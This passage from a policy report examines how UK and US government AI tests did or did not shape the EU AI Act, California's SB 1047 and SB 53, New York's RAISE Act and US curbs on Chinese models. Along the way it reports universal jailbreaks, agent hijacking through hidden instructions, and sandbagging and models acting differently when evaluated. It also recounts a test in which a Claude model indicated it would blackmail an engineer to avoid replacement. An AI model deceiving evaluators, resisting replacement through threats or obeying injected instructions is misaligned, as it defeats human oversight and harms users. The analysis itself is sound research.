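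The best-known trend is in hacking. AISI measured the length of its cyber tasks by experts' estimates of how long each would take a skilled human. The length of task that the best models could complete half the time rose from less than ten minutes in early 2023 to more than an hour in mid-2025, doubling about every eight months. AISI gave eight months as an upper bound, so the pace may have been faster. It later put the doubling time at about 4.7 months, according to the website Tech Jacks Solutions.

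In late 2023 models succeeded at less than 9 per cent of apprentice-level tasks, and two years later the best ones averaged 50 per cent. In 2025 AISI also tested the first model that could complete an expert-level task, which usually takes a person more than ten years' experience. Models did worse on a mock computer network where an attacker must get through a long series of stages. They increasingly managed the easiest of the first three stages but seldom the other two.

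Models had overtaken human experts in knowledge of chemistry and biology. People with PhDs scored 38 per cent on AISI's deliberately hard biology questions, while the best models scored up to about 61 per cent. The models' lead was even larger on questions about troubleshooting experiments. Models also wrote laboratory instructions, known as protocols. AISI had some of these checked in a laboratory, and they proved feasible.

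AISI also tested whether models help beginners, by asking people without a scientific background to write a protocol for recovering a virus. Those who used a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible one, compared with people who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds differ from probabilities, so if 20 per cent of the internet group had succeeded, for example, about 54 per cent of the model group would have. In other internal studies, novices with a model succeeded at difficult tasks in the laboratory, and those who consulted it more were more likely to succeed.

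Safeguard results had improved since 2024, but not everywhere. AISI looked for universal jailbreaks, which work across a range of harmful requests, and found one for every system it tested. For requests related to biological misuse, an expert needed 10 minutes to find one for a leading system and more than 7 hours for another released six months later. Biological misuse is among the best-defended areas. Safeguards against other kinds of harmful request were often much easier to bypass, and basic jailbreaks still worked on some recent systems. Resistance to jailbreaks depended on how much work the developer had put into its defences, and more capable models were not noticeably harder to jailbreak.

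The UK government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, acknowledged in one sentence that every system remained vulnerable to some form of bypass and added that "huge strides are being made". A minister could quote the first part to argue for a law on safeguards or the second to argue against one.

### From a result to a rule

Hardly any of AISI's results come with all four things that a rule about a dangerous product needs: a test that different people can repeat, a pass mark, a link between failing the test and some harm, and somebody who has to act. A drink-driving law has all four. The police have breathalysers, the law sets a limit, researchers have shown that drivers above it crash more often, and anyone above it must not drive.

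The jump from 10 minutes to 7 hours suggests an obvious rule, that a developer may not release a powerful model until its safeguards can withstand a certain amount of expert attack. The law could hold developers to this rule, since they build the safeguards and can improve them.

The test is hard to repeat, however, because the time depends on the attacker's skill and prior knowledge. The 10-minute result came from a weakness that was already public, so a system that takes seven hours to break may take ten minutes once someone publishes the method. A regulator could reduce the variation by giving several teams a fixed number of hours, but it could not keep the same test for years, which the National Physical Laboratory has been able to do with its photographs of volunteers.

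AISI's work also did not establish a pass mark. A rule that nobody be able to find a universal jailbreak would have banned every system AISI had tested. At least one developer could have met a rule requiring seven hours of resistance, but nobody has shown that seven hours is enough. AISI expected a novice to need far longer than an expert, which is reassuring if the danger comes from novices, but much less so if an expert posts the jailbreak online.

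AISI also cautioned that a model's compliance with harmful requests may not indicate the risk of harm, because the answers may be wrong or a novice may be unable to use them. The duty would not work for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, because users can cheaply remove the safeguards and the developer cannot patch copies it no longer controls.

The doubling time for cyber tasks comes from a test that is fairly easy to repeat, because scoring is automatic and AISI normally gives each model ten attempts. But the task lengths are experts' estimates, and testers have to write harder tasks as models improve. AISI also keeps the details of its most sensitive tests secret to prevent misuse, so an outside laboratory could not simply rerun them.

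A legislature could forbid the release of models that can do an hour's hacking, but the trend gives it no particular reason to choose one hour over two. Hacking skill also helps people who defend computers, and success in a simplified test does not show that a model could break into a well-guarded company. Above all, the trend is industry-wide, so it is not obvious whether to regulate the AI developers, the firms that write insecure software, or the hospitals and power companies that run it.

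A lawmaker could still use the trend to decide how often to revisit a rule, though not what the rule should prohibit. At one doubling every eight months, the length of task that models can manage nearly triples in a year. A law that let a regulator update a list of dangerous abilities every six months would therefore be a better fit than one that fixed the list for five years.

| Finding | Repeatable test? | Pass mark? | Link to harm? | Who must act? |
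|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models match experts on science questions (2024) | Yes, for those with the questions | Only a comparison with experts | Weak | Unclear |
| Claude solves 36 per cent of apprentice-level cyber tasks (2024) | Yes, but with few tasks | No | Weak | Developer |
| Length of cyber tasks doubles every eight months (2025) | Mostly | No | Indirect | No single party |
| Novices have 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol (2025) | Yes, but slowly | No | Closest of the five | Developer |
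| Expert needs 10 minutes or 7 hours for a universal jailbreak (2025) | In part | No | Indirect | Developer, except for open weights |

The novice study comes closest to measuring something a lawmaker would want to prevent, since it compares what people can do with and without a model. But a company that releases a new model every few months could not easily wait for such a slow study each time, so a practical rule would need a quicker test that reliably predicts the study's results.

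The AI Security Institute knew that pass marks were missing. It called clearly defined thresholds part of a "gold standard" for decisions about releasing AI models, but it first needed detailed models of how an ability could lead to real damage in order to set them. Without those detailed models, it wrote, evaluators could not turn their results into assessments of risk. A legislature that wrote a pass mark into law in 2024 would therefore have done so before its own testers knew how to set one.

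### Why the scores move

The simplest obstacle to using AISI's results is that most of them don't name the model or its developer. A committee could not ask the developer of "Green" why the model had answered 28 per cent of a set of harmful questions, or check whether the next version did better. Anonymity may have made companies more willing to give access. Lawmakers can write a general rule without names, but they need names to find out whether a company has kept a promise. Later results were more open about which models had been tested, as when UK AISI published its results for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and CAISI named the Chinese models it had tested.

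Scores also depend on how much effort testers put into the tools and software around a model. During the Claude test, AISI found that one of the model's tools was not working properly, and the score rose after AISI fixed this and another fault. The early version of o1 had trouble using tools, so both institutes had to adapt their software to help it. For the trends report, AISI spent two weeks improving the software around one leading model and raised its cyber score by nearly 10 percentage points without changing the model itself.

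This is a problem for a rule with a pass mark. A company that wants a low score for dangerous abilities has an incentive not to spend those two weeks. A government tester has the opposite incentive but often lacks the means. UK AISI has said that to find out what a model can really do, it needs a version without safeguards and the ability to train it further. In the trends report, it acknowledged that it often could not train models further and that it might be underestimating what they could do, particularly in the hands of an attacker.

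A model might also do badly on a test on purpose, which is called sandbagging. AISI confirmed that models can do this when instructed to, in ways that are hard to detect. It then searched more than 2,700 transcripts of its past tests for signs that any model had sandbagged unprompted and found none. In a few cases, though, models recognised that they were being evaluated and behaved differently. The search relied on what the models had written, including their reasoning, so it could have missed a model that underperformed without mentioning it. These findings provide no evidence that sandbagging has distorted AISI's published scores. But a legal pass mark depends on models behaving in tests as they will in use, and this becomes less safe to assume as they get better at telling the two apart.

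Some critics thought the approach was too narrow. The Ada Lovelace Institute argued in *Safety first?* (2024), published three days before AISI's first results, that evaluations could not determine whether AI products were safe in real-world conditions. Developers could train a model on the test questions or choose the tests that suited them. They could also give testers one version and release another, so that testers learned little about the product people used. In the o1 test, for example, the version the institutes received lacked some of the safeguards OpenAI planned for the public one.

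The Ada Lovelace Institute's deeper objection was that safety depends on where and how people use a system. Regulators can test a drug for a known purpose on known patients, but a language model may end up in a search engine, a bank or a hospital. The objection is convincing for harms such as bad medical advice, which depend on who asks and what they do next. It is less convincing for knowledge that would help someone make a weapon, which is dangerous in nearly any product that reveals it. The rules may need to require tests of the model itself for the few gravest dangers and tests of the product for the rest.

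The group did not want governments to stop testing. It wanted AISI to work with the regulators of particular industries, and a law giving them power to demand access and block unsafe releases. Andrew Strait, an associate director at the institute, said in ITPro's *AI safety tests inadequate, says Ada Lovelace Institute* that policymakers were right to see a role for evaluations but should be wary of basing policy decisions on them. These two positions are in some tension. Tests that are too weak to support a policy are also too weak to justify blocking a product, unless the law requires the company to show that its product is safe.

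### Fixes without a law

The findings did have one well-documented effect, on the models themselves. Developers usually publish a system card with a new model, describing how they tested it and what they found. The cards for the 2024 models, however, give little evidence of any influence. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* records that the joint test took place. In the system card for o1, OpenAI mentioned the institutes' evaluations but said they were "not included in this report".

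The companies gave much more detail in September 2025. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes how AISI had been attacking the company's safeguards against biological misuse since May. AISI worked on prototypes, which OpenAI strengthened and sent back for another round. The testing continued through the launches of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, and OpenAI responded with changes to its products, policy enforcement and the training of its monitoring software. By the end, a universal jailbreak required sophisticated techniques and so many suspicious attempts that OpenAI would probably have noticed and banned the attacker.

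CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent that could have let a skilled attacker take over the computer systems the agent was using. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. CAISI had received early access to the product but did this testing on the released version, so the public was exposed to the flaws for a time.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) similarly reports that both institutes tested the software that screens for jailbreaks on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release, and that Anthropic patched weaknesses they found. The company redesigned the safeguards in response to one universal jailbreak, because a patch would have stopped only that attack.

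These accounts come from companies with an interest in looking responsible, but the institutes support them. NIST said that CAISI's research and evaluations, carried out with AISI, led to concrete security improvements at both companies. UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* gives the two purposes of the work as helping developers and informing governments. It is harder to determine how much of the overall improvement was due to government testers, because OpenAI's safeguards also went through more than 5,000 hours of other testing.

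None of this is law, so courts cannot enforce a fix, and OpenAI's voluntary partnership does not oblige it to keep its improvements in the next model. Outsiders also cannot easily check that a fix is still in place. The trends report that recorded the 40-fold improvement also found recent systems with weak defences, so what one company learned had not spread to all the others.

One can still reasonably argue that such fixes lessen the need for law. A developer that repairs a flaw in a day helps its users more than a statute passed three years later, and it may share information more freely with a partner than with a regulator who can fine it. The argument fits British policy in 2024 particularly well. One of the government's conditions for legislating was that it could not be confident in voluntary measures, so each successful repair made that condition harder to meet. In the UK government's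 *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), ministers promised that the findings would inform policy decisions. But the key actions they listed were more testing, more work with developers and flexible regulation instead of "rigid, one-size-fits-all rules", with no new statute.

The argument is weak because it relies on the companies that cooperate. A law matters most for a developer that refuses access, or receives a report and does nothing, and the repairs at OpenAI and Anthropic are little evidence of how such a company would behave. A developer also cannot recall an open-weight model to repair it. OpenAI itself sought more than voluntary work, calling in *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* for federal legislation and a stronger CAISI, with the federal government leading the testing of the most advanced systems. It also had a commercial reason, since one national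 law would be easier to follow than a different one in each state.

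## 2024 to 2026: How the EU, California and New York wrote their frontier AI laws

The European Union, California and New York passed binding rules for the companies that build frontier models while AISI and CAISI were still learning how to test those models. Lawmakers relied on other sources for reasons to think the models were dangerous and for a way to decide which ones to cover, rather than waiting for results from government testing.

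### Europe's 10²⁵ threshold

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on general-purpose models with systemic risk. Companies that provide these models must evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Under *Article 51*, a model belongs to this group if it has "high impact capabilities". The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations.

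A floating-point operation is a piece of arithmetic, such as an addition or a multiplication. Engineers roughly estimate how many are needed to train a typical language model by multiplying the number of adjustable values in the model by the number of word fragments in its training data, then by six. A model with 100 billion values and 15 trillion fragments needs about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold. With 20 trillion fragments, the total is 1.2 × 10²⁵, and the heavier duties apply. This calculation doesn't require testing the model.

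Negotiators agreed on the threshold in December 2023, a month after Britain founded AISI and four months before AISI ran its first tests. The European Parliament approved the final text in March 2024, also before those tests. So neither the threshold nor the power to evaluate models in Article 92 has any link to AISI's findings or to CAISI's later ones.

*Recital 111*, part of the EU AI Act's preamble, describes training compute as "one of the relevant approximations" for what a model can do, and calls the compute threshold an initial one. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, adds that the threshold was meant to capture the most advanced models, which then came from a handful of companies. Epoch AI estimated that training a model at this scale cost tens of millions of euros. Europe's lawmakers thus used compute as a proxy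 for capability, and capability as a proxy for danger. They had good reason to think that more compute tends to make a model more capable, but nobody had measured the point at which models become dangerous.

Lawmakers also had a practical reason to prefer compute to test results. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, written by an expert group that advised the state's governor, explains that a developer can estimate training compute before training starts, but gets test results only once the model exists and learns how people use it only after release. A law that requires precautions during training must therefore identify the developers it covers before test results are available. The law firm Pinsent Masons makes a similar point about the AI Act, whose preamble assumes that providers will know in advance that they will cross the threshold, because training takes so much planning.

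Test results can still affect which models face the Act's heavier duties, through another soft trigger clause. The Commission can add a model that falls below the threshold to the systemic-risk group, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13* reproduces the criteria, which start with the size of the model and of its training data. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, they also include evaluations of the model's abilities and whether it has at least 10,000 registered business users. If AISI found that a small model could do something alarming, the Commission could therefore impose the heavier duties on that model without a new statute.

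In July 2025 the Commission published a Code of Practice, drafted by independent experts, to show companies how to meet the Act's duties. Signing the Code is voluntary, but the duties are binding. AISI's first results came out more than a year before the Code, so they could have influenced it, though they came too late to influence the Act. They could only have affected how companies test their models, because the Act already required testing. The AI Office's own evaluations could not have informed the Act or the Code, because its enforcement powers began only in August 2026.

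### SB 1047 and the veto

California's first attempt would have required more of developers than the EU did. SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener, reached the governor in September 2024. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) summarised it when analysing the bill that replaced it. SB 1047 covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have needed cybersecurity protections, a way to shut down the whole system and reasonable measures against critical harm. The bill would also have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk, required outside audits and created a state board that could change which models the law covered. If a model caused death or damage to property, the developer could have paid a penalty of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing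 used to train it, and up to 30 per cent for a repeat offence.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that a law covering only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He said he would not accept a solution that was "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He did not rule out a California-only law, but said it must be based on evidence and science. As an example of the right kind of work, he cited the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI), which was developing guidance on national security risks.

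This was close to the learn-then-regulate argument, with a government institute as one of the sources to learn from. But the institute had not yet published a test of any model. Its first results, on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, came out in November. The closest any government tester came to a "trajectory analysis" was AISI's trends report of December 2025, published more than two months after California enacted its frontier AI law.

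Senator Scott Wiener's office replied that Governor Newsom had criticised the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough, and called the idea that it had no basis in empirical evidence "patently absurd". Wiener had a point about the contradictions, since Newsom also wrote in his veto message that California could not afford to wait for a major catastrophe. Newsom named no finding that would have persuaded him to sign.

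Newsom's demand for evidence was reasonable for the bill's ban on models that pose an unreasonable risk. To enforce the ban, someone has to decide which models those are, and AISI's scientists did not know how to set a pass mark. The demand made much less sense for the bill's whistleblower protections, which a legislature can write without knowing what the models can do.

### What the expert group relied on

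After the veto, Newsom asked three scholars, Fei-Fei Li, Jennifer Tour Chayes and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, to lead a study of how California should govern frontier models. The group published a draft in March 2025 and the final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, that June. The report took no position on any bill.

The group argued that lawmakers could use history and simulations as evidence, as well as records of past damage, because nobody has to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do extensive harm. Tobacco and oil companies had learned of dangers from their own research while telling the public that the science was uncertain. The group saw this as a reason to make AI developers disclose what they know, but stressed that it was not accusing them of the same behaviour. It also cited an index of major developers' openness, in which they scored an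 average of 31 per cent for explaining how they reduce risks and 15 per cent for information on their models' effects after release.

The group relied mostly on the companies for evidence that the models might be dangerous. OpenAI had written that its models were "on the cusp" of helping novices create known biological threats. Google had reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro passed an early-warning level for cyberattacks. Anthropic had announced only a month earlier that it had added protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. The group also used work by outside researchers, including a test on which OpenAI's o3 did better than 94 per cent of expert virologists.

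The paper covers AISI's and CAISI's tests in one sentence, which says that their pre-deployment testing "may provide some guidance" on which risk evaluations to trust. None of its 145 references is a test report from either institute, although both had published their results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 about six months earlier.

AISI had some indirect influence. When the group recommended that developers explain their safety decisions, it cited a paper by AISI staff on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. It also took much of its account of AI's abilities and risks from Bengio's *International AI Safety Report*, whose secretariat was at AISI. These contributions were a method and a review of other people's research, not findings from tests.

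One likely reason for the neglect is that the companies' documents were easier to use. Anthropic had described in advance a level of ability that would require stronger protections, so readers could understand its announcement about Claude Opus 4 as a warning. The two institutes had declined to say whether the models they tested were safe, and a score of 36 per cent on apprentice-level hacking tasks is hard to recognise as a warning without a long explanation. But the group wanted lawmakers to "trust but verify", because a company that tests its own model also decides what to publish about it.

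### What SB 53 requires, and where it came from

Newsom signed Wiener's second bill, SB 53, a year after the veto, and it took effect in January 2026. It again covers models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. If a developer of such models has annual revenue above $500 million, it must publish a framework explaining how it identifies and reduces catastrophic risks, and it must publish the results of its risk assessments with each new model. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Only certain kinds of incident count, such as an attack with a biological weapon that a model helped to build.

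Smaller developers above the compute threshold publish a simpler report. Developers of either size must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days and alert the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Fines can reach $1 million per violation.

Shortly before the final votes, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection gave its members a 29-page analysis of the bill. It cites no test by AISI or CAISI, and it names the American institute only in a long quotation from the veto message. Its evidence on biological weapons is a classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which students got past chatbots' safeguards and identified four potential pandemic pathogens within an hour. For chemical weapons, it describes a 2022 experiment in which a modified drug-design system generated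 40,000 potential warfare agents in six hours. It also describes an Anthropic test in which a Claude model learned it was about to be replaced and indicated that it would blackmail the engineer in charge.

The classroom exercise is weak evidence because it had no comparison group, and the students might have found the same pathogens with a search engine. AISI's study of novices had a comparison group and would have been stronger evidence, but AISI published it about three months after the vote.

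On this record, no provision of SB 53 is linked to a government test, but other evidence did shape the text. The expert group had recommended requiring developers to report incidents and allowing users to do so. The committee cited this recommendation as the reason for a similar system in the bill, so this link counts as traced. Under the law, critical safety incidents also include a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, in a way that increases catastrophic risk. A link between this clause and the experiments on deceptive models is plausible, but companies and independent researchers ran those experiments.

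The published frameworks instead come from voluntary commitments by AI companies, which the bill turned into law, according to a statement from Senator Scott Wiener's office. The compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations is older than most of the evidence. President Biden used it in an executive order in October 2023, before either institute existed.

SB 53 therefore kept the threshold that Newsom had complained about, and added a revenue test that made the group of fully regulated companies even smaller. The expert group he had commissioned had warned against basing thresholds on a developer's size, as the revenue test does, because small companies such as China's DeepSeek can build powerful models. Business groups that opposed the bill quoted this warning.

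The second bill was acceptable mainly because it demanded less. It does not require anyone to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release, as SB 1047 would have, so the state needs to know much less to enforce it. It is what Casper and colleagues call a process regulation. For a law like this, an index showing how little companies disclose is more relevant than a test showing what their models can do.

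California could still fairly be called a success for gathering evidence before legislating. The governor asked for more evidence, a group of experts assembled it in only nine months, and a law followed. The experts relied on research that was mostly already public, and neither they nor the bill they influenced needed a state laboratory.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed a frontier AI bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on condition that lawmakers amend it, and signed the final version on 27 March 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the final law as a substantial overhaul that closely follows California's SB 53. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

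New York's law still differs from California's in some ways. The version Hochul signed in December gave developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's 15 days, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The final Act also creates a rulemaking office within the state's Department of Financial Services, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

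AISI's trends report had been public for three months by March 2026, so New York's lawmakers could have used it for the final version of their law. But these provisions have no link to a government test. New York copied some of them from California's law, and neither the reporting deadline nor the new office corresponds to anything AISI had measured.

Other states were moving in the same direction, despite federal plans to override such laws. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks in state bills, including those in Illinois, Michigan and Massachusetts. State legislatures were learning faster from one another than from government testers.

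### Using the law to gather evidence

Defenders of acting this early usually argue that a law can come first and produce the knowledge. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* presents disclosure as a way to create the information that future AI policy will need. Reason Foundation is libertarian and generally dislikes regulation, but its *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* welcomes SB 53 for a similar reason, arguing that the reporting duties should help policymakers refine their laws around demonstrated risks.

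The three laws should produce several kinds of evidence that a testing institute without legal powers cannot demand:

| Evidence | Who receives it | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| EU: access to a model for an evaluation | AI Office | Since August 2026, at the Office's request |
| California: risk assessments of released models | The public | With each new model, since January 2026 |
| California: risks from a developer's internal use of its models | Office of Emergency Services, in confidence | Normally every three months |
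| California: critical safety incidents | Office of Emergency Services; anonymous summaries go to the legislature and governor | Reports within 15 days; yearly summaries from January 2027 |
| California: warnings from whistleblowers | Attorney General, among others; anonymous summaries go to the legislature and governor | Yearly summaries from January 2027 |
| New York: annual report on AI safety | Published by the new state office | After the law takes effect in January 2027 |

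The reports on internal use are the best example. A developer may use a powerful model inside the company for months before releasing it, and an institute that relies on invitations may not see it until then. Companies also have a commercial reason to keep quiet. In a letter supporting SB 53, which the committee quoted, Anthropic warned that without such a law developers could face growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete.

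Scott Singer and twelve co-authors examined how the law was working in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026). Several of them had worked on the 2025 expert report, so they were partly assessing their own idea, and one has since joined the Office of Emergency Services. They write that previously hypothetical risks were now documented, since models had exploited unknown software flaws and got into outside databases without permission. But in November 2026, more than ten months after the law took effect, some basic questions about it were still open, including which companies such rules should cover, how detailed the frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. Singer and colleagues also wanted California to improve its ability to evaluate models and to make sure that the government hears enough about serious incidents.

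The legislature removed several sources of evidence from SB 53 before passing it. An earlier version required independent audits from 2030, protected contractors as well as employees who reported dangers, and counted more incidents in which nobody had yet been harmed. Because the final law mostly counts actual harm, the state may not hear about near misses. One argument for the narrower definition is that the expert group itself had advised starting with a small, well-defined set of incidents, because other reporting systems had collected so many trivial reports that nobody could find the important ones.

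The loss of the audits is harder to defend. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants stronger rules, argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the state has no systematic way to verify that companies follow their own frameworks and would have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. California has therefore written the "trust" half of its experts' advice into law more fully than the "verify" half. A state institute with a right of access could supply some of the missing verification, so the two approaches depend on each other more than their supporters tend to admit.

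### When a threshold turns out to be wrong

The main objection to legislating early is that lawmakers may choose the wrong cutoff and be unable to change it later. A compute threshold can end up covering too few models or too many. Suppose that better training methods halve the computation needed for a given ability every year. A model that takes 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations today is above California's threshold. In three years, a developer could build an equally capable model with an eighth of the computation, or 2 × 10²⁵ operations. SB 53 would not apply to the new model, although it would be just as dangerous. As computing gets cheaper, more companies can also afford to cross the EU's lower threshold with models that are no longer near the frontier.

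*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* adds that a count of training operations is less informative now that developers also let models compute for longer when answering and train them on the output of larger models. It concludes that lawmakers should not use training compute alone, and that if they use it at all, it may work best as an easy first filter for deciding which developers deserve a closer look. Some commenters on the draft wanted a stronger rejection of compute thresholds and others thought them useful and necessary, but all accepted that they have significant flaws.

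A bad threshold matters less if it is easy to change. In the EU, Article 51 requires the Commission to adjust the threshold as technology develops. The Commission does this by delegated act, which takes effect unless the Parliament or the member states' governments object. SB 1047 would have given its board a similar power, and early versions of SB 53 gave one to the Attorney General.

The final version of SB 53 has a weaker mechanism. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, as published online by Public.Law, requires California's Department of Technology to "assess recent evidence and developments" every year and recommend whether to change the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The definitions should reflect the scientific literature and accepted national and international standards. The department must consult academics, companies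 and developers of open-source software, and it may propose replacing compute with a measure of what models can do. Its first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027.

The review gives AISI and CAISI their clearest chance to influence Californian law, because their results are the kind of recent evidence the department must assess. But the department can only advise. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that the definitions stay the same unless the legislature passes another bill. For decades, the Bureau of Mines likewise gave sound advice on coal dust but could not make anyone follow it.

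A legislature can reasonably want to keep such a decision for itself, because changing a definition changes who has to obey the law. It also helps that a mistake in a disclosure law has fairly minor consequences. Even if the threshold is too high and the law misses some dangerous models, the public learns more than it would without a law. In SB 1047, the same threshold would have decided who needed a shutdown system before training could start, so a mistake there would have been much more serious.

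## 2025 to 2026: US evaluations of Chinese models and the restrictions on them

California and New York wrote their laws without government test results. Chinese models are a better case for studying the influence of testing, because the US government tested them and restricted their use in 2025 and 2026. It may have restricted them because of what CAISI found. Or it may have already wanted the restrictions and used the findings symbolically, to defend them. For several of the restrictions, the dates alone are enough to tell which explanation is right.

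### Bans before any test

In January 2025 the Chinese start-up DeepSeek released R1, which rivalled American models but had cost a fraction as much to build. Some federal agencies and several states soon banned DeepSeek from government devices, according to SecurityWeek's *Bipartisan Bill Aims to Block Chinese AI From Federal Agencies*. In February, Josh Gottheimer and Darin LaHood, two members of the House intelligence committee, backed a bill to extend the ban across the federal government. Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025) quotes Gottheimer, who called DeepSeek "a five-alarm national security fire" and claimed to have evidence that the Chinese Communist Party was using it to steal Americans' data. A Senate bill with the same aim would have given the White House budget office 60 days to write standards for removing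 the app, according to Congress Docket's summary, *A bill to prohibit the use of DeepSeek by the executive agencies*.

*DeepSeek Unmasked* (2025), an April report by the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, alleges that the DeepSeek app sends user data to China and creates security vulnerabilities, that the model covertly censors information, and that DeepSeek appears to have built it with stolen American technology.

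Two months later LaHood and three other members of Congress introduced the No Adversarial AI Act. It would bar federal agencies from using AI that foreign adversaries control, with exceptions for research and counterterrorism. The Federal Acquisition Security Council, which reviews supply risks in government purchasing, would identify the systems to ban.

CAISI published its evaluation of DeepSeek on 30 September 2025. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* describes it as the first time a government agency comprehensively assessed DeepSeek against leading American models. The bans of early 2025 came before the evaluation, so they have no link to it. Either bill, if Congress passed it as first drafted, would also be graded as having no link.

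### What CAISI found in DeepSeek's models

CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks, some public and some it had built with universities and other agencies. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the best American model beat DeepSeek's best on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and hacking, where the American model solved over 20 per cent more tasks.

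The most useful result for a government buyer concerned agent hijacking, in which someone hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read, such as an email, and the agent follows them instead of doing its user's task. Agents running on R1-0528, the most secure of the three models, were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents running on leading American models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details.

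CAISI also found that, with a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. This is alarming, but it is a weaker reason to keep DeepSeek off government devices, because few civil servants are likely to ask for help with a crime. DeepSeek's models are also open-weight, so a determined criminal does not need a jailbreak.

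The American model GPT-5-mini did about as well as DeepSeek's V3.1 and cost 35 per cent less on average, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. DeepSeek's listed prices were lower, but its model was slower and could take in less text at once, so it needed extra passes to finish the same work.

CAISI reported that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models did. TechRepublic reported that V3.1 echoed such narratives in 5 per cent of its answers in English and 12 per cent in Chinese, compared with 2 to 3 per cent for the American models. In English, the difference was therefore closer to twofold than fourfold.

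### DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

CAISI tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April 2026 and published the results on 1 May. CAISI (2026) put the model about eight months behind the leading American models, roughly level with GPT-5. DeepSeek's own results put it two months behind. The choice of benchmarks explains much of the disagreement. DeepSeek selected its own, while CAISI committed to its list in advance. On a public set of graduate-level science questions, V4 Pro scored 90 per cent, one point below Anthropic's Opus 4.6. On a software test that CAISI built and kept private, V4 Pro scored 44 per cent and Opus 4.6 scored 60 per cent.

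To put many benchmarks on one scale, CAISI adapted a method that examiners use to compare students. It gives each model an ability *θ* and each task a difficulty *δ*, and takes the chance of success to be

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*θ* − *δ*)).

CAISI then converts the abilities into points, and a lead of 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5 had about 14 times the odds. If V4 Pro had a 20 per cent chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would have about a 78 per cent chance.

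The finding on cost had reversed since 2025. V4 Pro cost less than GPT-5.4 mini, the American model closest to it in ability and price, on five of seven benchmarks. Depending on the benchmark, it was between 53 per cent cheaper and 41 per cent more expensive.

The Beijing company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes it as probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. CAISI found it similar to GPT-5.2, which was six months older, in general ability, and to Opus 4.6, which was only four months older, in hacking ability.

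GLM-5.2's security results were mixed. It refused most of the plainly malicious hacking requests, even with a jailbreak, but never refused on ten tasks that requested working attacks on software and stated no criminal purpose. It answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models did, but fewer than other Chinese models. CAISI also tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks and selected the most effective one for each kind of task, but none of them hijacked GLM-5.2. More persistent automated attacks did succeed, though the American closed models resisted those for longer.

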